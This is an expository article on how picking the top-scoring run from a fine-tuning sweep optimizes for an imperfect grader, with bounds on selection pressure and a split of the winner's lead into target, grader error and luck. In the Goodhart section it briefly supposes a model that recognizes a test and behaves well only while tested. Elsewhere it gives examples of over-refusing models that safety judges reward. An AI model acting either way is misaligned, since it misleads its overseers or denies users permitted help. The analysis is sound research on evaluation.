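# Selection pressure from picking the best of many fine-tuning runs

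## How choosing among runs optimizes for the grader

Fine-tuning takes a language model already trained on a very large body of text and trains it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance so that it follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests. A fine-tuning run is one complete training of this kind. It is defined by its starting model, its data, its settings (such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model) and its random seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Everything except the seed makes up the recipe. Training proceeds in many small steps, and developers usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way.

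Developers usually train a sweep, a set of runs that differ in recipe or seed, and compare the results. Each model they could pick, whether from the end of a run or a checkpoint partway through, is a candidate. A grader scores each candidate. It can be a benchmark with an answer key, a classifier that flags unsafe text, or a second language model acting as judge. The grader is an imperfect measure of the target, which is the quality the developer wants, such as safe behavior in real use.

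Picking the best of many runs is ordinary practice. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which studies training on pairs of better and worse answers, tested four learning rates, two strengths of the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point, and four dataset sizes, then repeated the best configuration with five seeds. For the open model family in *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers swept learning rate and dataset size, used an evaluation suite to find the best checkpoints, and also read some of the output.

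In such a sweep, the grader gives each candidate one score, and the developer keeps the candidate with the highest. This selection optimizes for the grader's score, even though the score isn't used to train any of the candidates.

### Why one recipe gives many models

Two runs of the same recipe rarely produce the same model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains that the seed affects both the order of the training examples and the starting values of the parameters. Those values can differ even though the starting model is fixed, because common efficient methods such as LoRA add small new matrices to the model, train only those, and initialize some of them randomly.

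Kirouane and Petrocheilos (*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 2026) spent several weeks building new training sets for a model that reasons in Greek before they retrained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same benchmark. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe they had measured.

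Fixing the seed does not fully remove the variation. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel and round as they go, so the total depends on the order in which the partial sums are added, as *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes. The rounding differences are tiny, but training can magnify them. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports an experiment that changed one weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows and held everything else equal. The finished models varied about as much as they did under any other source of randomness.

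In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested when training is sensitive to small changes. They trained a network for a while, copied it, slightly changed one copy's weights, and trained both on the same data in the same order. In networks that started from random weights, changing a single weight early in training reliably led the two copies to different solutions, but later in training it did not. Pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, which should make fine-tuning less sensitive to small changes, although stability varied greatly between tasks and sometimes fell with more pre-training.

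Runs that produce different weights can still get similar scores. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes another open model family, reports average benchmark scores for runs that repeat one recipe with different seeds. Five runs of the 8-billion-parameter model all scored between 59.8 and 60.1. Three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model scored 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. The developers kept the best single run at each size.

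### Selection without a gradient

Ordinary training computes a gradient, which shows how to change each of the model's weights slightly to improve the result, and then adjusts the weights accordingly. When a developer only chooses among finished runs, the grader's scores aren't used to compute a gradient for any model, so the winner has the same weights it would have had without the grader.

Choosing among runs changes which weights the developer ends up with. Suppose that, through accidents of data order, a quarter of runs produce a model that opens its answers with an apology, and that the judge gives such models a small bonus. A developer who trains one run has a 25% chance of getting an apologetic model. If the runs are otherwise alike, a developer who trains ten and keeps the top scorer gets an apologetic model whenever at least one of the ten apologizes, which happens with probability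 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

Picking the highest-scoring run favors anything that raises the score, including real safety, longer answers, and a lucky draw of test questions. The more closely a trait and the score vary together across candidates, the more strongly selection favors that trait. If the candidates do not differ on a trait, selection cannot increase it, however much the grader rewards it.

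If the developer starts the next batch of runs from the winner and repeats the cycle, the gains can accumulate, much as in breeding. Evolutionary strategies train models this way, by generating variants of a model, scoring them and moving toward the better ones. *ESSA* (2025) presents an evolutionary method for aligning language models without computing gradients. Eicher (2026) applies the idea to generations of models, in a simulation where a model's test score determines how much it contributes to the next generation. On that account, selection pressure is how heavily measured performance counts in the decision to use a model again.

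Training on a grader's score is a different procedure from choosing among runs by their scores, and the *Olmo 3* pipeline includes both. The developers chose checkpoints by their evaluation results, then used reinforcement learning with rewards that came partly from a language model acting as judge. In reinforcement learning, the score affects the weights: answers that get a high reward become more probable, the updated model produces the next answers, and the process repeats over many updates. This can build up behavior that no run of the original recipe would have shown, whereas a single choice from a sweep can only return something the recipe had already produced without the grader's help. The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that the two uses of a metric differ in kind, not just in strength. That is plausible for one choice from one sweep, but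 the distinction is less clear over many rounds of choosing, since each round can build on what the grader rewarded in the last.

### What a score contains

The score S of a candidate splits into three parts:

S = T + E + L

T is the target, the quality the developer wants. E is grader error, the part of the score that would persist on fresh test items but does not reflect the target. L is luck, the part that would change if the developer scored the same candidate again on fresh items or fresh samples of its answers. All three can help a candidate get the highest score in a sweep.

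Luck comes mostly from the limited number of test questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the error from drawing 1,000 particular questions at plus or minus 3.4 points, and found that differences between training runs were roughly twice as large. Those training differences are not luck in the sense used here, because a model spoiled by its seed would do badly on new questions too. The judge can also add some luck. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) repeatedly ran eleven language models from 2023 and 2024 as safety judges. Results barely changed between runs for eight of them, but changed by 3.1 to 5.7% for the other three.

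The simplest form of the winner's curse comes from luck. The highest of several noisy scores tends to belong to a candidate whose noise was favorable, so it overstates that candidate's quality. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, describe this as the normal condition of model development, where teams choose among checkpoints and recipes after one pass over a finite set of questions. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the term "same-item optimism" for gains that look larger on the items used to make the choice than on unseen ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, give the same warning about the top result of their AI research agents, which was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

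Grader error is harder to detect, because a larger test does not shrink it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant paired each answer with a copy that added an opening apology but kept everything else, including the harmful content, and asked the judges which was safer. The correct verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favored the apologetic copy by a net 97 percentage points, Command R favored the original by 49, and Command R Plus showed almost no preference. Near-identical pairs exaggerate the problem. When the answers came from two different models, which is closer to real use, adding apologies to one side moved GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts by 15 points. That is still a large shift in a sweep where candidates differ by two or three points. Judges that agreed better with human raters were not necessarily more resistant to the apologies.

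Repeating the test will not expose this kind of fault. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) warns that a judge may score consistently and still be biased, for instance toward models of its own family. Using a panel of judges does not necessarily fix this, because the case for averaging several judges assumes that their errors are independent and roughly cancel, as *aipsy-judge* (2026) points out.

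Whether a lower score reflects grader error depends partly on what the developer wants. The low-scoring Greek model left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for its two sibling models. A developer who cares only about reasoning would count any points it lost for this as grader error, while one who needs answers in a fixed format would count the omissions as a real defect.

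### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, two of which matter most for choosing among runs. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal, so the winner's score overstates its worth. In extremal Goodhart, selecting for very high values of the measure leads to unusual cases where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds.

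In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, selection alone can cause the regressional and extremal types of Goodhart's law. Keeping every state of the world whose measured value exceeds a threshold is enough. The other two types need more. In the causal type, the person in charge intervenes on the system and so changes how the measure relates to the goal. In the adversarial type, another agent with its own aims exploits the measure. Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives choosing an algorithm by its test performance as a case free of the causal type, since the choice does not change how the algorithm performs. The adversarial type could arise if a candidate recognized the test and behaved well only while it lasted.

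Under regressional Goodhart alone, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes, the top scorer is still the best bet, and the developer's only mistake is expecting too much of it. Under extremal Goodhart, the top scorer can be a bad choice. For example, a model that refuses every request would get a perfect score from many safety judges. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. If very large discrepancies are not too rare, optimizing the measure further can do harm.

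### Two measures of selection pressure

The first measure is KL divergence, which states how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let P be the distribution of models that a single run would give, and Q the distribution of the model the developer holds after choosing. Then

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x) / P(x)]

where the sum runs over possible models x. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If a developer reruns a recipe until a model lands in the better half of what the recipe can produce, every model in that half becomes twice as likely and the rest drop out, which gives ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For picking one of n independent runs the figure cannot exceed ln n.

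The second measure is the winner's lead, which is the gap between its score and the candidates' average score, divided by the standard deviation of their scores. In *Tulu 3*, the winning 70B run scored 1.1 points above the average of its three seeds, while the winning 8B run scored only 0.2 points above the average of its five. Dividing by the standard deviation reverses the order, giving leads of about 0.85 for the 70B run and 1.7 for the 8B run, though the 8B figure is rough because the scores were rounded to one decimal. By this measure, the choice among the 8B runs was more selective, even though their scores varied much less.

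The winner's lead in score can be large even when the KL divergence is small. If scores were pure luck, the winner of a large sweep would still score two standard deviations or more above the mean, but choosing it would be the same as drawing a model at random, so the KL divergence between the distribution of chosen models and the distribution of all trained models would be zero.

### The running example

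Suppose a developer wants a safer model and trains 64 runs, saving 10 checkpoints from each. A language model marks each checkpoint's answers to 200 test items as safe or unsafe, and the score is the percentage marked safe. The developer keeps the top scorer and may start another 64 runs from it. Each cycle of training, scoring and selection is a round, and the developer completes up to five. Each round produces 640 candidates, for a total of up to 3,200, but checkpoints from the same run resemble each other and so don't count as separate draws.

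Across runs, the score varies for the three reasons already given, and the three parts are independent of one another:

| Part of the score | Variance (squared points) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 4 | 2 |
| Grader error | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Luck | 8 | 2.83 |
| Whole score | 14.25 | 3.77 |

The figure for luck is the variance in the score of a model that passes about 80% of 200 safe-or-unsafe verdicts, which is 0.8 × 0.2 / 200 = 0.0008, or 8 squared percentage points. Treating luck as independent from run to run is a simplification. Chen and Li observe that candidates from the same base model often succeed and fail on the same questions, and a hard set of items that lowers every score equally does not change which run scores highest.

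## How far picking one of n runs can move the result

The developer in the running example trains 64 runs and keeps one. The number of candidates limits how much that choice can change the result, regardless of what the grader measures or how well.

To find the limit, we can treat the sweep as n draws from P, the distribution of models that a single run would give. We assume for now that the draws are independent, each model has one fixed score, and no two models tie. Most of the mathematics comes from research on best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a grader picks one. The same algebra applies when the draws are whole models.

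### The winner's density and KL divergence

Let F(s) be the probability that a single run scores s or less, and f(s) the corresponding density. The winner scores s or less only when all n runs do, which happens with probability F(s)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's score:

n F(s)ⁿ⁻¹ f(s)

Dividing by f(s) leaves n F(s)ⁿ⁻¹, the factor by which selection makes a model with score s more or less likely than in a single run. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves this result for any continuous score.

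Picking the best of 64 runs multiplies the probability of ending up with a model by 64 if it is the best the recipes could produce, by about 34 if it is at the 99th percentile, and by 1 if it is at about the 94th. Models below that point become less likely. A median model is picked only if the other 63 all score lower, so its probability is multiplied by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, taken over winners. Write u for F(s). For a single run, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the winner it has density n uⁿ⁻¹, so

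KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = ln n + (n − 1) ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ ln u du

Integration by parts gives −1/n for the last integral, and therefore

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| Number of runs n | KL divergence (nats) | ln n (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 2.08 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.16 |
| 640 | 5.46 | 6.46 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.91 |

The growth is slow, since going from 64 runs to 1,000 takes almost sixteen times as much training and adds 2.7 nats. The row for 640 assumes 640 separate runs, so its value is too high for 64 runs with ten similar checkpoints each.

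### Where the formula is too high

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which several papers on best-of-n sampling have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. The best of n draws is the better outcome with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so selection can at most double that outcome's probability. The true KL divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. A sweep behaves this way if the grader only passes or fails each model and half of the runs pass.

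More generally, the formula is close when every outcome is so rare that n draws seldom repeat one, and loose when the winning outcome is common, meaning that n times its probability is well above 1. In another of their examples, the best of five outcomes had a probability of one in 10,000. The KL divergence leveled off early and rose again only as n approached 10,000, when the best outcome began to appear.

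Even rounding differences give two training runs different weights, so exact duplicates are not a concern. Tied scores can matter, as with the pass-or-fail grader, but with 200 test items scores move in steps of half a point, so ties barely lower the figure.

Luck matters more, because when a score includes it, the formula describes the winning model together with its test result, and the model alone moves less. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the upper bound to a setting that covers this case, requiring only that a winner with a given score be a typical model with that score. If all three parts of the score in the running example follow normal distributions, picking the best of 64 runs moves the distribution of models by about 1.2 nats, not 3.17. The rest comes from selecting for a favorable draw of test items.

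Mroueh also bounds the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with a parameter α that gives more weight to the largest factors as α grows:

D_α ≤ ln[nᵅ / (α(n − 1) + 1)] / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL formula. For 64 runs, it gives 3.47 nats at α = 2 and approaches the logarithm of the largest single factor, ln 64 or 4.16 nats, as α goes to infinity.

### A limit that also holds for correlated runs

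Real runs are rarely independent. They share a starting model and usually most of their data, and developers often train a fixed grid of recipes instead of drawing recipes at random. A cruder limit holds without any of the earlier assumptions.

A model picked at random from any finished sweep of n models has a 1/n chance of being the winner. So if the winner has some property with probability q, the random pick has it with probability at least q/n. Selection can therefore make a property at most n times as likely as it would be under a random pick.

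The factor inside the KL divergence therefore never exceeds n, so the KL divergence is at most ln n. The proof doesn't use the grader, so this limit holds even if the grader is broken, a person chooses by hand, or someone tries to pick the worst model. If the pick is from all 640 checkpoints in the running example, the limit is 6.46 nats, however similar the checkpoints are.

A sweep can reach the cap, for example when one of 64 recipes always produces a certain habit, the others never do, and the grader always ranks the run with the habit first. Picking the winner instead of a random run then raises the chance of getting the habit from 1 in 64 to 100%.

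Statisticians use the same counting argument. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied analysts who repeatedly consult one test set, and they give the tuning of training settings as a prominent example. If k bits can describe all the earlier results an analyst relies on, the chance of a misleading conclusion grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. This bound requires no assumptions about the data. Naming one run out of 64 takes six bits, so if a test set has a 1 in 10,000 chance of overrating any given run by more than some margin, it has at most a 0.64% chance of overrating the winner by more than that margin.

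A related limit applies to expected harm. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for "quantilizers", agents that pick at random from the top fraction of their options instead of taking the best one. If an agent picks from the top 10%, the expected harm is at most 10 times that of picking at random from all the options. If it picks from the top 1%, the limit is 100 times. A developer could likewise pick at random from the best eight of 64 runs in a sweep. This would lower the limit from 64 times the expected harm of a random run to 8 times, but it would also lower the expected score.

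### Rare properties

The cap is most useful for a rare fault that the grader rewards. Suppose 1% of runs learn to refuse almost every request, and the grader always gives such models the top score. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of 64 has the fault, and so that a faulty run wins, is 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. If only 0.01% of runs have the fault, the probability is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴, or 0.64%, which is almost 64 times the original rate. With 1,000 independent runs, the probability is more than 99.9% at the 1% fault rate and 9.5% at the 0.01% rate.

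A developer needs about 0.69/p independent runs for an even chance of ending up with a fault of probability p, which is 69 runs for the 1% fault and about 6,900 for the 0.01% fault. A modest sweep can therefore easily produce a one-in-a-hundred fault but is very unlikely to produce a one-in-a-million fault.

These figures assume that the grader always ranks faulty models first. With a smaller scoring advantage, a faulty model is much less likely to be picked. If a fault present in 1% of runs adds one standard deviation (3.8 points in the running example) to a normally distributed score, the best of 64 runs is faulty about 7% of the time.

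Selection has its largest effect, in percentage points, on properties that are moderately rare. Mroueh bounds the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. For 64 runs the bound is 92 percentage points. A property found in 6.4% of runs reaches this bound if the grader always ranks runs with the property above runs without it, because the winner then has the property in 98.5% of sweeps.

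### How far an average can move

Many quantities of interest are matters of degree, such as the length of a model's answers or how safe the model really is. A bound on how far selection can move the average of such a quantity X depends on how often X takes extreme values. X is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if, for every number λ,

E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2)

This means, roughly, that extreme values of X are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

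Let Δ be the difference between the average of X among winners and its average among all runs. A standard result, the Donsker–Varadhan formula, implies that for every positive λ

KL ≥ λΔ − ln E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≥ λΔ − λ²σ²/2

where the expectations are over single runs. Rearranging gives Δ ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 KL)/σ, which yields

Δ ≤ σ √(2 KL)

Mroueh derives this bound and applies it to best-of-n sampling. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) likewise notes that the gain in true reward can grow no faster than the square root of the KL divergence. The table compares the bound with the expected top score among n independent normal draws, both in standard deviations above the mean.

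| Number of runs n | Bound from the KL formula, √(2 KL) | Bound from the cap, √(2 ln n) | Expected top of n normal draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.55 | 2.04 | 1.42 |
| 64 | 2.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| 640 | 3.31 | 3.59 | 3.11 |
| 1,000 | 3.44 | 3.72 | 3.24 |

For normal scores, the KL bound is only 6 to 9% above the true value. In the running example, the bound on the winner's expected lead over the average score is 9.5 points, and the actual expected lead is 8.8 points.

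Selection raises the score efficiently for the distance it moves the distribution. If scores are normally distributed, the most efficient way to move 3.17 nats is to shift the whole distribution up by 2.52 standard deviations. Picking the best of 64 runs moves the same distance and raises the score by 2.34 standard deviations. Balasundaram and Rameshwar found that selection matches the optimum exactly only if scores have a fixed maximum and become exponentially rarer below it.

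The same bound applies to each part of the score, with that part's own σ. The target can contribute up to 5.0 points, grader error up to 3.8 and luck up to 7.1. The three cannot all reach their limits, because they would add up to far more than 9.5 points, but the bound does not determine how much each contributes to the lead.

The parameter σ can be larger than the standard deviation, and using the standard deviation in its place can make the limit far too low. If the 1% fault is scored as 1 when a run has it and 0 when it does not, the standard deviation is about 0.10. Multiplying that by 2.52 gives a limit of 25 percentage points on how much selection can raise the fault's frequency, but the actual rise in the earlier example is 46 points. Because the score is so lopsided, the correct σ is about 0.33, which gives a valid limit of 82 points. For quantities with somewhat heavier tails than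 a normal distribution, Mroueh's bound has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence itself, so the average can move further.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a bound on how much luck inflates the winner's score, which holds however strongly the candidates' scores depend on one another. On average, the winner's score exceeds its expected score on fresh items by at most σ√(2I). Here σ describes the luck in one candidate's score, and I is the mutual information between the scores and the identity of the winner, which measures how strongly the choice depends on luck. I is at most ln n, reached when the candidates are equally good and independent luck decides the winner. If one of 64 runs is instead so much better that it would win 90% of repeated tests, with the other 63 sharing the rest equally, I is about 0.74 nats and the limit falls from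 2.88σ to 1.22σ.

### The reference point, and choosing models versus answers

All of these limits compare the winner with the sweep it came from, not with the starting model. If the training data teach every run to agree with whatever the user says, even a randomly picked run has that flaw. The developer then ends up with a model very different from the original, although selection contributed nothing to the flaw. The MIRI summary similarly warns that a quantilizer's guarantee depends strongly on the distribution it picks from. The limits also cover only a single choice, and each later round of selection can move the result further, up to a limit of its own.

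The 3.17 nats cover the model's behavior on all prompts together. Suppose the developer instead keeps one model, has it write 64 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and has the grader pick the best answer to each. The KL divergences of independent choices add up, so this procedure allows 1,000 times as much movement, or about 3,170 nats. Papers on best-of-n sampling usually report the average per prompt, which makes the two procedures look equally strong. Beirami and colleagues found that divergences also add up within a single answer. If the grader picks the best of n continuations for each block of text, the total is at most the KL formula multiplied by the expected number of blocks.

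Choosing the best answer to each prompt is far more likely than choosing the best whole model to produce behavior that takes many coordinated answers. Suppose a phrase appears in 10% of answers, independently across answers, and the grader always scores answers with the phrase higher. Choosing the best of 64 answers to each of 1,000 prompts produces the phrase on every prompt with probability (1 − 0.9⁶⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 31%. If the developer instead trains 64 models that each use the phrase at this rate, collects one answer per prompt from each, and chooses one model, the probability is at most 64 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

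A small total can still greatly change the answer to every prompt if one trait shapes all of a model's answers. For example, if one run in 100 has learned to refuse almost everything, picking one of 64 runs can turn helpful answers into refusals on all 1,000 prompts.

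## How much of the winner's lead is real

In the running example, the best of 64 runs scores about 8.8 points above the average. Part of that lead comes from safer behavior, part from grader error and part from a favorable draw of test items. If the three parts are independent and normally distributed, exact formulas give the expected size of each.

### The expected lead

Let σ_S be the standard deviation of the score across runs, and let κ_n be the expected value of the largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Stretching a normal distribution stretches its expected maximum by the same factor, so

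expected lead = κ_n σ_S

The density of the winner's score, n F(s)ⁿ⁻¹ f(s), gives κ_n as an integral. With Φ for the standard normal distribution function and φ for its density,

κ_n = ∫ x n Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

*Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a version of this integral for every rank. It has no simple solution for large n, but a computer can evaluate it quickly. κ_n is 2.34 for 64 runs, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists values of 0.56 for two runs, 0.85 for three and 2.07 for 32. Doubling a sweep from 32 to 64 runs therefore adds only about a quarter of a standard deviation to the lead.

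The lead also varies from sweep to sweep. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a standard deviation of about 0.45 for the largest of 64 draws. In the running example, that is 1.7 points around the average lead of 8.8.

### How the lead divides

When the three parts are independent and normal, the expected target of a run with score s lies on a straight line:

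E[T | S = s] = E[T] + [Var(T) / Var(S)] (s − E[S])

The slope of this line is the covariance of T and S divided by the variance of S. That covariance equals the variance of T, because grader error and luck are independent of T.

The runs are independent of one another, so once the developer knows the winner's score, learning that the other 63 runs scored lower adds no information about its target. The formula therefore applies to the winner as it does to any other run. Averaging it over winners gives

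expected target lead = [Var(T) / Var(S)] × κ_n σ_S = κ_n Var(T) / σ_S

The same argument works for grader error and for luck, so the lead divides among the three parts in proportion to their variances.

In the running example, the target accounts for 4 of the score's 14.25 squared points of variance, so it makes up 28% of the 8.8-point lead, or 2.5 points. Grader error makes up 16%, or 1.4 points, and luck makes up 56%, or 5.0 points.

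A developer who could measure the target directly and picked the best of the 64 runs would gain 2.34 × 2, or 4.7 points. Picking by the score gives a little over half of that. In about 8% of sweeps, the winner's target is below the average of all runs.

Scoring the winner again on fresh items with the same grader removes the luck, so the expected lead falls from 8.8 points to 3.9, which still includes 1.4 points of grader error.

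### Breeding and the optimizer's curse

Animal breeders have used this result for almost a century. A farmer who breeds only from the cows that give the most milk will get calves that grow up to give more milk than the herd's average, but not as much as their mothers, because some of the mothers had better feed or a good year. The breeder's equation is

response = h² × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the herd's average, and the response is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation that parents pass on. In a sweep, the selection differential is the winner's lead in score, and the target's share of the variance replaces h².

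In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) trace the equation to a 1937 textbook by Jay Lush and apply it to language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring version. Their tests on held-out items mostly agree with the equation.

The second source is decision analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) examined people who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. In their example, quoted on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased and has a standard deviation of one, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, which is κ₃. The person choosing should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

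The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, because luck then decides the choice less often. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is still 0.54, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler first reported 0.22, then corrected an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the average. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical Bayesian analysis for this, as did a similar article published a year later. Such an analysis uses the spread of all the estimates to determine how much to shrink each one. In the running example, a developer would multiply the winner's lead by 0.28 to estimate its lead on the target. The same run still ranks first because every lead shrinks by the same factor.

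A developer cannot calculate that factor from the scores alone. The number of items gives the variance due to luck, and subtracting it from the variance of the scores leaves 6.25 squared points for the target and grader error combined. Separating the two requires another measure of the target, such as careful human review of a few dozen runs.

### More test items

Luck affects scores less on a larger test. Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that the variance of an average score is inversely proportional to the number of independently drawn items. In the running example, going from 200 to 2,000 items cuts the luck variance from 8 to 0.8, which lowers the variance of the whole score to 7.05 and its standard deviation to 2.66.

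| Test items | Expected lead | Target | Grader error | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| 2,000 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| No limit | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0 |

(All figures are in points for the best of 64 runs, and rounding means that some rows do not add up exactly.)

The winner's lead is smaller with 2,000 items, but much more of it is real. Selection on grader error also gets stronger, from 1.4 to 2.0 points, because with less luck in the score, the choice depends more on lasting differences between runs, including grader error. For example, if the judge gives apologies higher scores, a longer test identifies the most apologetic run more reliably.

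The winner has 0.56 points of grader error for every point of target, whether the test has 200 items or a million. Only a different grader or a different set of runs can change that ratio.

Whether to pay for more items or a better grader depends on how many items the developer already has. With 200 items, removing all grader error would raise the target gain only from 2.5 to 2.7 points, while using ten times as many items would raise it to 3.5. With 2,000 items, a perfect grader would raise it from 3.5 to 4.3 points, while unlimited items would raise it only to 3.7.

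These figures assume that the items are independent. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for questions that share a passage made the standard error three times as large. A developer who turns 200 prompts into 2,000 by rewording each one ten ways may therefore reduce the effect of luck much less than the table suggests.

### Luck that all runs share

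All 64 runs answer the same 200 items. If those items happen to be easy, every score goes up by a similar amount. The luck of run i therefore has two pieces:

L_i = C + H_i

C is the same for every run, so it doesn't affect their ranking or the winner's lead over the average. H_i is specific to run i, and only its variance belongs in the formulas for the lead.

Suppose half of the luck variance in the running example, 4 of the 8 squared points, is shared. The expected lead is then 7.5 points instead of 8.8, with 2.9 points coming from the target, 1.6 from grader error and 2.9 from luck. Treating all luck as independent makes the choice look less reliable than it is.

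The shared piece still affects the score the developer reports. With a variance of 4, it typically shifts every score in the sweep by about two points. On a fresh set of items, it is as likely to lower the scores as to raise them, so on average it does not add to the winner's curse.

The amount of luck that runs share depends on its source. Miller separates luck in the choice of items from luck in the sampling of answers. The distinction matters because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. When the same items are hard for two models, the luck from the choice of items cancels in the difference between their scores, but the randomness in their sampled answers remains.

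Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, using the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For the difference between their scores, the standard error from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of that from sampling answers. In such a case, a developer can rank the runs much more accurately by having each run answer the existing tasks several times, without writing new ones. Wang calculates that averaging 36 answers per task would cut the total standard error of the difference to about a quarter.

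Public leaderboards also give every model the same tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's curse on SWE-bench Verified by repeatedly drawing random subsets of tasks and ranking the models again, which allows for any correlation between models. They estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the 79.2% scored by the two models tied for first among 173. If all 173 had been equally good, with independent luck, the formula would have given about 4.9 points. The estimate is much smaller because few of the models were serious contenders and because they shared some of their luck. Even so, 7 of the 13 new records set on that leaderboard in 2025 beat the previous record by less than 0.9 points.

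### When a higher score means a worse model

So far grader error has been independent of the target, so the winner has always been better than average in expectation. In general, if the target and the score are jointly normal,

expected target lead = κ_n Cov(T, S) / σ_S

With luck independent of everything else, Cov(T, S) = Var(T) + Cov(T, E). Picking a higher scorer therefore lowers the target when

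Cov(T, E) < −Var(T)

Selection is harmful only if grader error falls by more than one point, on average, for each extra point of target. This can happen only if grader error varies more than the target, because the size of a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. In the running example, grader error has a standard deviation of 1.5 and the target has a standard deviation of 2, so no correlation between them could make selection harmful.

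A different grader could make the winner worse than the average run. Suppose the developer wants a model that refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones, but the judge marks every refusal as safe. Runs that refuse too much are worse on the target and have more inflated scores. If grader error has a standard deviation of 4 and a correlation of −0.75 with the target, and the rest of the example is unchanged, the best of 64 runs scores 9.4 points above average but is 1.2 points below average on the target. In a larger sweep, the winner is even worse on the target, because κ_n multiplies the loss as well as the lead in score.

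*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies the same normal model without the luck term. It proves that if the target varies more than the error, the expected target keeps rising as the developer raises the score required to pass, whatever the correlation between target and error. But among the models that pass, the correlation between score and target shrinks toward zero, so the score becomes less useful for separating the best candidates. In the running example, on average, the winner's score is 1.4 points higher than the runner-up's, but its target is only 0.4 points higher.

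### Heavy-tailed grader error

Under a normal distribution, the probability of a deviation falls so quickly with its size that a very high score most likely comes from several moderately large parts, not one enormous part. In the running example, the expected breakdown for a run 20 points above average is 5.6 points of target, 3.2 of grader error and 11.2 of luck.

If grader error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, a very high score most likely comes from a single huge error. In that case, the run is no better than average on the quality the grader is meant to measure.

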